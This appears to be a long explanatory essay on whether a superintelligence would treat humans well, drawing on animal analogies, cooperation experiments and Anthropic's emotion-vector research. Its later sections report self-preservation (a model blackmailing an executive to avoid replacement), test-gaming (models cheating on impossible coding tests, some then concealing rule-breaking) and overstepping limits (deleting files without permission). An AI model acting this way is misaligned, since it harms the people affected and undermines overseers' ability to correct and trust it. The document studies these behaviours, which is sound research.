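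This weakens the comparison with the motorway, since the builders can't warn the ants but could warn a village. It doesn't remove the danger. Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything we can do, and then we would have less to offer it than ants could offer us. Communication doesn't guarantee fair terms either, since slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and used that ability to give them orders.

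### What it would take for humans to serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer reverses the comparison. He imagines that ants had managed to make humans do what the ants want, as judged by the ants' own concepts. He uses seven short memoirs by the humans who serve the ants to show what success would look like.

In the first, humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but they never study anything the ants can't understand. So when a disease comes, the humans don't know what to do, and the colonies die. In the second, humans have more freedom, and they get strong satisfaction from killing an anteater near a colony. They therefore cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the anteaters beside the colonies so they can kill them there. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. The ants would hate this if they understood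 it, but nobody could explain to them what a farm is.

The next three memoirs describe safer arrangements, in which the humans learn about the fungus that is killing the ants but face limits on what they may do. In one, they help only with the usual tasks. In another, they may only give the ants information, and they have no way to tell an ant about infection. In a third, they may act on their knowledge, but only in ways an ant would recognise, so they can steer a sick ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. Each rule prevents something like the anteater farms but also stops the humans from saving the ants.

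In the sixth memoir, humans treat the anthill as sacred but are willing to change everything else. Human laboratories cover Mars, and people are spreading through the galaxy to protect ants that don't know what a planet is. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand everything humans do. It decides to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that there is a right answer, because an ant that could understand the question would no longer be much like an ant.

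The humans in Conitzer's stories all act out of concern for ants, a motive the ants would approve of, but the results are useless, terrible or bizarre. Eden's kind of forecast relies on a lack of concern, while these stories suggest that concern might not be enough if the more intelligent side has options the other side can't conceive of. A person could therefore know a superintelligence's motive and still be unable to foresee its conduct.

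But the stories depend on a superintelligence being able to understand things that people can't. If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything that can be understood, a superintelligence could explain its version of the anteater farm to us and we could object. Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident that, with enough effort, we could follow whatever an AI was doing. He points out that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after developing it. This is weak evidence, because physicists use the theory with great success and can explain its predictions to one another. They may understand it even if they lack a comfortable mental picture of it.

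Conitzer acknowledges that his analogy has limits. People are creating AI, whereas ants did not create us, and he leaves aside how anyone would bring about each arrangement. He also thinks that many researchers working on controlling AI have a more modest system in mind. It might be far ahead of us only in speed or engineering, or it might imitate people very well without much understanding. It might even surpass us intellectually in every way but have no experiences of its own, and so not know what it is like to be a person. Methods that fail in the memoirs could still work on such systems. His stories describe outcomes that are possible if the gap is wide enough, but they are not evidence of how wide it will be.

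### Whether abler people cooperate more

Comparisons between people come closer to isolating the effect of intelligence than comparisons between species, which can't separate it from everything else that differs between a person and a pig. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested whether groups of people with higher scores on an intelligence test cooperate more. The working paper reports 792 participants across all versions of the experiment, recruited from a university's students.

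The students first took a reasoning test and a personality questionnaire. Two days later they returned to play games for money, in sessions that the researchers had filled with either higher-scoring or lower-scoring students. Nobody told the students how they had been grouped, and hardly anyone guessed. The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately chose to cooperate or defect in each round. They got 48 units each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After every round there was a three-in-four chance that the same pair would play again. Otherwise, each player moved on to a new partner.

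A player can always gain by defecting in the current round, but may lose more later. With a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 4 × 48 = 192 units each. A player who defects from the start against a partner who cooperates in the first round and defects in every round after that can expect 50 + (3 × 25) = 125.

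Both kinds of session began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the 45 minutes, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring ones. Much of the difference arose because lower-scoring players more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two units but lost their partner's trust. The two groups did equally well in a different game that offered no such temptation.

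Other results in the same experiment are evidence against the idea that intelligence makes people nicer. When Proto and colleagues asked players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel good, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Players who scored high on agreeableness, a trait that includes trust and altruism, cooperated more at first, but the effect faded.

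The researchers also ran sessions in which the chance of another round was only one in two. Mutual cooperation then earned 96 units, compared with 75 for defecting at once, a much smaller advantage than in the longer game. In both versions, a player who offers cooperation to someone who always defects loses 13 units compared with defecting from the start. If the only strategies are offering cooperation and always defecting, offering cooperation makes sense when the partner is at least 16 per cent likely to do the same in the longer game, and at least 38 per cent likely in the shorter one. Cooperation in the shorter game was low in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session where it rose. Proto and colleagues concluded that the more intelligent players were "not unconditional cooperators" but were better at recognising and carrying out a profitable strategy.

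The strategy works because the partner can retaliate. If a weaker player had to keep cooperating whatever happened, the stronger player could expect 4 × 50 = 200 units from defecting in every round, compared with 192 from cooperating. The skill that led students to cooperate with their equals would lead a purely self-interested player to exploit someone weaker. A superintelligence might be the stronger player in its dealings with us, so we can't use the study as evidence that it would treat us well.

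Proto and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they mixed students with high and low scores. Cooperation rose among both, and their earnings converged, so the higher-scoring players don't seem to have enriched themselves at the others' expense. But these players did not know their partners' scores. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players learned their partners' scores, because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In another game, both players gained by coordinating, but each preferred a different outcome. When the difference between the outcomes was small, the higher-scoring players tried to force the one they preferred, and when it was large, they gave way.

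So even among students, knowing about a gap in ability changed behaviour, though not always in the same direction. These players still had equal power within the game, since those who scored lower on a reasoning test could defect just as freely. No experiment with students can reproduce a relationship in which one side could safely ignore the other.

### Eight principles for a sentient superintelligence

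In a paper for a 2026 conference on artificial general intelligence, Van Belle tries to work out what a superintelligence would think of us morally. He assumes that the machine is sentient, holds moral beliefs and acts on them. He then proposes eight principles it might follow and gives his confidence in each.

| Principle | What the superintelligence would do | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | Treat lesser beings well, in the hope that its own successors will treat it well | High |
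| Increasing morality | Have more compassion, fairness and similar qualities because it is more conscious | Low |
| Increasing moral acuity | Make finer moral distinctions, for example between one person and humanity as a whole | High |
| Increasing variance | Differ from other superintelligences in its morals more than people differ from one another | High |
| Insurance | Preserve other species because something valuable might be lost with them | High |
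| Precaution | Protect beings that may be sentient, even if it isn't sure | High |
| Bloodline | Favour humans because they made it, as people favour their parents | Low |
| Gradualism | Give less sentient species fewer rights and resources than its own kind | High |

Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list, and that the confidence levels are subjective and meant mainly to invite discussion. A "high" rating therefore reflects only how plausible he finds a principle. His two low ratings are sensible. He doubts the principle of increasing morality because power corrupts and because a machine might become powerful without becoming more conscious. He doubts the bloodline principle because care for parents and children has a biological history that a machine wouldn't share.

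The paper's idea of *recurprocity* combines "recursive" and "reciprocity". Suppose machine A expects a more powerful machine B to replace it. A spares humanity, hoping that B will spare A in turn. But B has no obvious reason to copy A's example unless B also expects a successor. If a machine knew it would be the last, it would have no such reason to be kind. The machine before it could foresee this and would lose its own reason too, and so on back to A. The argument works best if every machine expects a successor, much as the students' cooperation depended on a good chance of another round.

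Even then, B would have to reward A for how A treated someone else, whereas a student who retaliates in the game is responding to how a partner treated *her*, and may gain by it. People who expect to meet a superintelligence already have this reason to treat animals well, so a researcher could begin to gather the missing evidence by asking whether they treat animals better than other people do.

The principle of increasing variance makes the other principles harder to use as a forecast. If superintelligences would differ morally more than people do, we could infer little about any particular one from what a typical one would believe. Having more machines also makes it less likely that all of them would be benevolent. If each of ten machines independently had a 95 per cent chance of being benevolent, the chance that all ten were would be only about 60 per cent. The benevolent ones might restrain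 the others, but Van Belle worries that the evil ones might win, as he thinks often happens in human politics.

The principles of precaution and gradualism can also both be true without protecting us much. Many people already accept both for lobsters. They agree that a lobster may feel pain and that the law should take some account of this, but they rank its interests below their own wish to eat it. A superintelligence could likewise hold every principle that Van Belle rates highly and still give our interests very little weight.

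He hopes that a superintelligent AI might value something we have and it lacks, such as our bodily experience of falling in love or enjoying a meal. But he points out that people value sharks for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horns. These animals would be safer if nobody wanted their fins or horns. Being valuable to a more powerful creature helps us only if it wants us to live well, and not merely to have us or use us.

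Van Belle's practical advice is easier to test than his principles. For example, he recommends that developers remove as much hateful and violent material from training data as they can without making the system naive, because this may give later systems a better moral starting point. Researchers can already test whether a model trained on the filtered data behaves better, but they would still have to guess whether any improvement would last as models became much more capable.

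### The objection that all this is speculation

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects that predictions of a takeover by superhuman AI rest on assumptions without evidence. He rejects the idea of intelligence as a ladder with ants near the bottom, humans higher up and superintelligence above us. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody ranks squirrels above us. Kelly expects many kinds of artificial mind, each better than us at some things but none better at everything.

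Parts of Kelly's essay are out of date. He wrote that he could find no evidence of AI's abilities growing exponentially and that experts had no measure of intelligence. Researchers now have several broad measures of progress, including Epoch AI's capabilities index. But the core of the objection doesn't depend on the state of AI at the time.

We know of only one species with general intelligence in the human sense, and a single case can't show how conduct changes as general intelligence increases. We also can't tell which human traits come from intelligence. Humans are apes that talk, eat meat, and raise helpless children in groups, and any of these facts might explain why we pamper dogs and cage pigs. Chimpanzees and bonobos have brains of similar size but treat strangers very differently. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so nobody has been able to check a forecast about one.

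People also tend to choose the analogy that matches what they already expect from a superintelligence. Someone who expects it to crush us by accident compares us to ants, someone who expects affection compares us to dogs, and someone who expects to be left in peace might mention a nature reserve. Humans are the more intelligent side in all of these comparisons, so we can't use facts about humans to decide which one applies, and a comparison chosen because it fits an expectation can't be evidence for that expectation.

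The draft chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* applies Bostrom's point about evolved aliens to animals. We can reasonably guess what an animal wants because its body and brain have a good deal in common with ours, which need not be true of AI.

This objection applies to hopeful forecasts as much as to fearful ones. If Eden can't infer from pigs that a superintelligence would be indifferent, nobody can infer from the 2022 Act that it would be compassionate. The claim that a superintelligence would only be a faster version of us is also speculative, even though it adds nothing but speed to what we know. It assumes that human motives come with general intelligence, and the only evidence for that is that every generally intelligent species so far has been human. Kelly's prediction that no single machine will do everything better than us is speculative too. He supports it with the engineering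 principle that every design involves trade-offs. That principle is relevant, but a machine can make trade-offs and still beat us at everything we do, just as a modern car can be faster, safer and more economical than one from 1920.

### Two replies

One reply, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also give to sceptics, is that uncertainty doesn't make an outcome safe. Suppose engineers tell a town council that they don't know whether an old dam will hold if the reservoir is filled. The council can't conclude that the dam will hold, and the danger of a collapse is a reason to find out before filling the reservoir.

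This reply is correct but easy to overuse. Anyone can invent a disaster that nobody can rule out, and we can't take precautions against all of them. The council should worry about the dam because it knows how water presses on a wall and how old walls fail, even though it doesn't know how strong this one is. It has less reason to worry about a curse on the valley, though it can't disprove that either. The reply works best when there is some account of how the harm would come about.

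Another reply is that some forecasts do offer such an account and don't depend on animals. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the same online supplement as their essay on curiosity, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that a superintelligence would keep us because we are interesting. They doubt it would value interest for its own sake, but argue that even if it did, it could use our matter and energy to make something that interested it more. If it wanted a record of history, it could store a description of us instead of keeping us alive. Their argument is about the most efficient way to achieve a goal, so it doesn't depend on whether people are kind to ants.

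An argument about efficiency still depends on the exact form of the goal. Suppose a machine has enough material for 1,000 minds, and gives each human mind a score of 5 for interest and each mind of its own design a score of 9. If it simply adds up the scores, it will make 1,000 minds of its own design and keep no humans. But it might get bored of repetition, so that having four times as many minds of one kind is only twice as interesting. The value of *h* humans and *d* designed minds would then be

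5√*h* + 9√*d*, where *h* + *d* = 1,000

and the best choice would be about 236 humans and 764 designed minds. A taste for variety would be enough to save some people, though it wouldn't ensure that they had good lives. Yudkowsky and Soares in fact expect that the outcome would be horrible even if a superintelligence found humans, or something like them, the most fascinating thing possible.

We can therefore examine their forecast in a way we can't examine the comparison with ants, by identifying which assumption produces the bad result and asking whether real systems are likely to satisfy it. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would add up its scores or get bored, but that is a question about how training shapes goals, which researchers can begin to study.

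### What a supported prediction needs

A reliable forecast needs both good measurements and a good explanation. For example, if a girl is 100 centimetres tall at the age of four and grows 6 centimetres a year until she is ten, a straight line fits her height very well, but it predicts that she will be 2.56 metres tall at thirty. Her doctor won't believe this, because bones lengthen at growth plates, which close during adolescence. The doctor needs the measurements to know how fast the girl is growing and the explanation to know when she will stop.

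Predictions about a superintelligence also concern a system outside the range of anything we have measured. To support one, we need a mechanism by which intelligence would produce the predicted conduct, since otherwise we can't tell whether intelligence or one of the many other things that might explain the conduct is responsible. We also need a trend measured over a range of abilities, because a mechanism can be real but too weak to matter. Finally, we need a reason to expect the trend to continue beyond that range.

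The experiments on cooperation meet the first two conditions fairly well. Proto and colleagues have a plausible mechanism, which is that abler players are better at giving up a small gain now for a larger one later. They measured its effect in groups with different scores, but they compared only two levels of ability, both within the range of university students, so the result is only weak evidence of a trend. It fails the third condition because the mechanism depends on the partner's ability to retaliate. Once one side is powerful enough to ignore retaliation, we have no reason to expect the trend to continue and some reason to expect it to reverse.

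Eden's claim about indifference has a problem at an earlier step, because he describes a trend that nobody has measured. The examples of dogs and pigs suggest that the trend would be weak at best. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a mechanism but no measured trend. Their forecast and Van Belle's principles could still be true, even if unsupported.

A precaution also needs less evidence to justify it than a prediction does. People install smoke alarms without predicting a fire, because they know how fires start and an alarm costs little. A plausible mechanism for a catastrophe could be reason enough to test systems carefully, even if nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is. But someone who claims to know how a superintelligence *will* feel about us or treat us needs all three parts.

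Researchers can look for the first two in language models. They can test a mechanism directly by changing a model's internal states and seeing what happens to its behaviour. They can also give the same questions to models of very different ability. The third part will remain the hardest to supply, because even the most capable model measured so far falls short of a superintelligence.

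## Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

People expected thinking machines to have something like emotions long before such machines existed. In 1967 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, considered a mind that has many needs but can attend to only one thing at a time, in a world full of sudden threats and opportunities. Such a mind needs a way to stop pursuing a goal once it has done well enough or spent too long on it. It also needs a way to interrupt what it is doing when something more urgent comes up, and Simon identified emotion with this kind of interruption. For example, if a woman filling in her tax return smells smoke, fear makes her stop and go to the kitchen.

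The philosopher Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher argued in 1981 that robots would have emotions for a similar reason, without anyone deliberately adding them. An intelligent robot with many motives and limited time would need mechanisms that let urgent motives disturb its current thinking, and emotional states would arise from the way those mechanisms interact.

This argument applies to a superintelligence too, because even a mind a million times faster than ours can't think about everything at once. But it doesn't show that the machine's emotions would be like ours, since an ordinary computer also interrupts its work when someone presses a key, and people don't call that fear.

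In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably not". They argue that an AI doesn't have to be like a human to solve problems well, or even to imitate humans well. Similarly, a detective can work out what a jealous husband will do next without feeling jealous. They advise asking what behaviour an AI needs to succeed. They expect AIs to act as if they want things because it helps them win. As with curiosity, they think a machine could get the benefit without the human feeling.

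Both sides could be right, since a capable mind might need states that serve some of the functions of emotions, and those states might otherwise be nothing like ours. But language models are a special case because they learn from text written by people who had emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) compares a language model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect how he behaves on stage. If the comparison is accurate, changing a model's internal representation of fear should change what the model does. The change should have little effect on the model's own choices if the representation only helps it describe frightened people.

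### A direction for each emotion

The researchers tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models. They started with 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write stories in which a character feels each emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives further details of the procedure. The model wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion. The researchers instructed it never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through things like the character's actions, sensations and thoughts.

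The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its *activations*, the long list of numbers that makes up its internal state at each fragment of text. For each emotion they calculated

emotion vector = average activations in stories about that emotion − average activations in stories about the other emotions

They removed from this the main ways in which activations vary across emotionally neutral conversations. The result is a direction in the space of possible internal states.

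This example shows how researchers use such a direction, with two numbers standing in for the thousands in a real state. Suppose the "afraid" direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the model's current state is (3, 1). Researchers multiply the matching numbers and add the results to get a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. To steer the model towards fear with a strength of 2, they add twice the direction to the state, which becomes (4.2, 2.6). The reading rises to 4.6, and the model continues from the altered state. Researchers can also subtract the direction to steer the model away from fear.

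Anthropic's researchers first checked whether each vector was active in contexts that fit its emotion. In a large collection of varied documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. The researchers also varied a single number in otherwise identical prompts. In one example, a user says how much Tylenol (a painkiller) they have taken and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model replied, and the "calm" vector less active.

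Barenholtz shows why the check with numbers matters. He represented each word by a fixed vector, computed from the words that usually appear near it, and each story by the average of its words' vectors. This method ignores word order and doesn't use a language model to read the story. He applied it to 709 stories about 12 emotions, which another model had written to the same instructions because Anthropic had not released its own stories. When he scored two stories for an emotion that only one of them was about, that story got the higher score about 84 to 88 per cent of the time. The method did about as well at separating descriptions of pain from similar sentences, a distinction that other researchers had found in the activations of 25 openly available models.

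A direction that picks out stories about grief may therefore be detecting only the vocabulary those stories share. The Tylenol result is harder to explain this way, because changing a single number would barely alter the average of the prompt's words, and the same number could be a safe dose of another drug. Barenholtz's criticism also excludes experiments that change a model's behaviour.

The vectors are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. Similar emotions have similar vectors, and the two main ways in which the vectors differ correspond roughly to *valence*, how pleasant an emotion is, and *arousal*, how energetic it is. Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, for example, but fear has higher arousal. This is good evidence that the model has learned how human emotions relate to one another, but weaker evidence that it has emotions of its own, since it could learn those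 relations without having emotions.

The emotion vectors can represent anybody's emotions. While the model writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and when the story ends they may return to tracking those of the model's own role in the conversation. Anthropic calls them "local" because they represent whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is about to produce and don't continuously track its mood.

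### What steering changed

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. They showed the model two at a time and asked which it preferred. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of those vectors while the model read an option increased its preference for that option.

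They also used a staged blackmail scenario in which the model works as an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read desperate messages from other people. It spiked again as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided to blackmail the executive, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

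Without steering, the model chose blackmail in 22 per cent of attempts across a set of similar scenarios. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that steering it towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, while steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. These figures come from an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says that the released model rarely blackmails anyone in these tests, so the figures show how much the vectors can affect behaviour but not how often customers should expect blackmail.

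Other emotions had less simple effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from nervousness also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less. These results fit the comparison with an actor quite well, since a furious person may ruin a plan that a mildly angry one would carry out.

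The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one task, it had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. The model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The vector's activity fell once the code passed the tests. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

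When the researchers steered away from "calm", the model cheated with obvious excitement, writing outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. In those cases, someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of the state that was causing the model to cheat.

Steering experiments show what an emotion vector can do, but not how much it contributes to a particular decision when the model isn't steered. The unsteered recordings help with this, because the "desperate" vector rose at the moments when a desperate person might have turned to blackmail or cheating. Together, the experiments are fairly strong evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has functional emotions in at least a limited sense, and that it is more like the actor than the detective. Anthropic does not claim that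 the model feels anything, and these experiments could not show whether it does.

### What emotions do in animals

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think that even the term "functional emotion" is too strong. They argue that emotions in animals affect both how an individual interprets a situation and how its whole system operates in response. When a person becomes afraid, her attention narrows, her decisions speed up and her body prepares to act. They consider these changes part of the fear itself.

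Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracks the emotional significance of a conversation, somewhat as a person does. But studies of the human brain have generally not found one consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. The pattern varies between people and occasions. They therefore think that a consistent "afraid" vector is more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like fear itself.

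This objection may give too much weight to the consistency. Averaging over 1,200 stories always produces a single vector for each emotion, however much the individual cases differ. The averaging would hide the kind of variation that brain researchers find, so a single vector is poor evidence for or against a resemblance to human fear.

Their objection about how the whole system operates is stronger. A language model runs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every fragment of text, and they see no sign that an active emotion vector narrows the model's attention or speeds up its decisions. They regard the vectors as one more feature of the context that influences what the model writes next.

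Results from a more capable model partly answer this. In the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes real coding sessions in which the model did something destructive without permission, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. The researchers cut off each session's record just before the destructive act and had an earlier version of the model continue from there many times. Steering this version towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it less likely to stop and deliberate and more likely to act destructively. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects.

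A change in whether a system stops to think before it acts is a change in how it operates, not only in what it writes. That is at least close to the change in decision-making that Goldenberg and Gross were looking for. They would also want lasting changes in several processes at once, such as attention and motivation, which this experiment did not measure. They do not require a body or conscious feeling, and they accept that a crowd can be afraid if its collective attention narrows and its decisions speed up.

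### Emotions or situations

Calm made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to blackmail or cheat, but "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the newer Claude Mythos Preview more destructive. The tasks were different, and people show a similar contrast. A relaxed driver is less likely to panic in a skid but may pay less attention to a warning light. Anthropic suggests that unpleasant emotions make Mythos Preview stop and think while pleasant ones make it act at once, much as people in a bad mood tend to ruminate.

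Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes instead that the model may mainly represent the kind of situation it is in, such as having few options left or being watched, and do whatever usually follows in such situations in its training text. People describe those situations in emotional language, so researchers who look for emotions would find directions that partly match the model's representations of situations. Steering with the "desperate" vector would then work by pushing the model towards representing a situation with no good way out.

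Some of Peiris's evidence is suggestive. Steering the newer model towards the personality trait "perfectionist" made it more careful in the same way as steering it towards paranoia. Both might put the model in a situation that calls for caution. She also points out that when the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality, the "desperate" vector rose during its failed attempts, and the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose when it confidently presented a wrong proof. She finds satisfaction with a wrong answer odd if the vectors represent emotions, but students are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right. The model's composed cheating under the "desperate" vector isn't decisive either, because desperate people can hide their desperation.

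Peiris suggests deciding between the two explanations by looking at two coding sessions in which early versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic reported that internal features linked to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but gave no readings for the emotion vectors. If those vectors stayed flat during the concealment, the 171 emotions would not account for something important about the model's conduct. Developers who watched for spikes of desperation as an early warning, as Anthropic has suggested they might, would then miss some of the behaviour that worries them most.

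The model may have learned what desperate people do, or what people do when they have run out of options. Either way, its responses come largely from human writing. For predicting a superintelligence's conduct, which explanation is right matters less than whether such a system would still respond in these ways.

### States without a history

A person's feelings about others usually depend on what has happened between them. Marzieh Zare, a psychologist, argues that present language models lack this kind of history. In *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), she accepts that emotion vectors affect what a model does, but distinguishes this from *character*, a stable set of emotional dispositions that belongs to a particular agent. She thinks that character requires three things:

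- **Something at stake.** Some internal condition must matter to whether the system can keep working. A robot can't ignore an empty battery, but a language model can ignore or contradict a sentence that describes one.
- **A continuing past.** Events must change how the system evaluates things later. A file of old conversations is not enough if the system only looks things up in it.
- **A lasting self.** The system must connect its past and its concerns to values that persist when the instructions change.

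A model may be in a "resentful" state while it writes resentful sentences, but a person who resents an injury remembers it as something done to her and may act on it years later. If Zare is right, people who fear that a superintelligence will resent how we treated its predecessors are imagining a system with more than functional emotions. Developers might build such a system, since they already give AI agents memories and long-running tasks. Zare warns that a system with a stake in its own survival could be dangerous.

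Her requirements seem reasonable for lasting attitudes such as gratitude and loyalty, though they may not all be necessary, since someone with severe amnesia can still be reliably kind. And a system doesn't need a lasting character to do serious harm. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was highly active only briefly, but long enough for the model to write the email.

Zare also concedes that a model could inherit the relations between emotions from human text without having emotions of its own. Steering doesn't rule this out, because an emotion vector may affect the model's output only by changing which words it predicts a character would write. This matters a good deal for whether the model has emotions, but less for whether it is safe, because if the character can send real emails, the executive receives the same threat either way.

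### Whether the likeness would last

The evidence suggests the resemblance to human emotions has two sources. According to Anthropic, the emotion vectors come largely from pretraining on human writing. Post-training then taught the model to play a particular human-like character and changed how active the vectors were. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

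Human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness, so a system that inherited our emotions perfectly could still treat people well or badly. Some examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 are encouraging. Its "loving" vector became active before it replied to a sad user, and its "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, lower-income customers who spent heavily. But the model also learned what contempt is like from human writing, and developers could train a model to play a contemptuous character. If we knew that a superintelligence had human-like emotions, we would know the range of responses available to it, but we still couldn't predict how it would respond to us.

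A future system might also learn much less from people, and gain most of its abilities by attempting automatically scored tasks in simulations. It would no longer need to track a letter-writer's anger to predict the next line, so it would lose one of the main reasons to develop human-like states. Simon's reason would remain, because the system would still have several goals and limited time. It might develop states that interrupt its work or make it more cautious, but none that resemble shame or affection. By the strict definition, its motives could then differ from ours in kind.

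Training on text written by other AI models would not necessarily have this effect. Those models learned from people, so their stories about grief would pass on human patterns indirectly. Claude wrote the stories the researchers used to find the emotion vectors.

Claude Mythos Preview is the nearest thing to evidence about more capable models. Anthropic gave the final model and the version that had only been pretrained the same text to continue. Most emotion vectors were about equally active in both, though vectors for traits such as rigour were more active in the final model. Post-training had therefore not erased the human-like states. Mythos Preview could also show something like mounting distress. When a tool it needed returned no output, it made 847 attempts to work around this. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, the "desperate" vector built up gradually, and the "sorry" vector rose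 as the model repeatedly redrafted its apology.

There are also signs of difference. Anthropic compared several of its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, and found that their task preferences correlated more consistently with the arousal of the emotions involved (0.35 to 0.43) than with the pleasantness of those emotions (−0.14 to 0.22). Peiris notes that Anthropic took this to mean the readings reflected engagement more than pleasure. The link between pleasant emotions and preference in Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore not hold generally, even among closely related models.

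None of this isolates the effect of model size or reinforcement learning. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures emotion vectors in models of the same design while varying how much they learn from human text and how much from automatic scores. The comparison of Claude Mythos Preview before and after post-training covers only one model, and reinforcement learning was only part of what changed.

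Measuring how active the vectors are would also not show whether they still affect behaviour. Anthropic found that the effects of individual internal features on behaviour often changed during post-training. A future system might keep an "affectionate" state because it helps in conversations with people, even if that state no longer affects what the system does when nobody is talking to it. To detect this, researchers would need to repeat the steering experiments at several stages of training and check whether each emotion still changed the system's choices.

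## How models' values change with size and with training

Anyone can ask a model what it prefers, whereas steering a model requires access to its internal activity. Researchers can also ask very small and very large models the same questions to see whether the answers change with size. Most forecasts about a superintelligence lack a measured trend of this kind.

### From forced choices to a utility function

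In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of events. These ranged from the trivial, such as receiving a kayak, to the momentous, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times. Because a model with no preference may pick the same letter every time, they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which turns that habit into an even split. In this kind of work, saying that a model prefers an outcome means only that the model chooses it more often.

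The researchers then looked for a utility score for each outcome that would account for the choices. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.5 and a σ of 0.6, and the kayak has a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 0.8. The difference in means is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit the recorded choices, and the researchers check them against pairs they left out.

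Scores may not fit a model's preferences well. A model might prefer the fall in poverty to the kayak, the kayak to $500,000, and $500,000 to the fall in poverty, and no set of scores could reproduce that circle. If a model chose at random, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form circles.

### What grew with size

In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three options produced circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Utility scores fit the models' preferences steadily better as model size increased, without the sudden jumps seen in some test scores. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per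 cent of the time.

For many of these trends, the researchers ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, rather than by number of parameters. A model's score depends on how well its developers trained it as well as on its size, so these are trends in capability rather than size alone. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because a model that barely understands a question can't answer it consistently.

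More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because developers pretrain their models on much of the same text. Reassuringly, most of the more capable models disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power over people, though a few did not.

The researchers also took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, described a future in which its preference was reversed, and measured how negatively the model rated that future. Larger models rated reversals of their strongest preferences more negatively. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts something similar.

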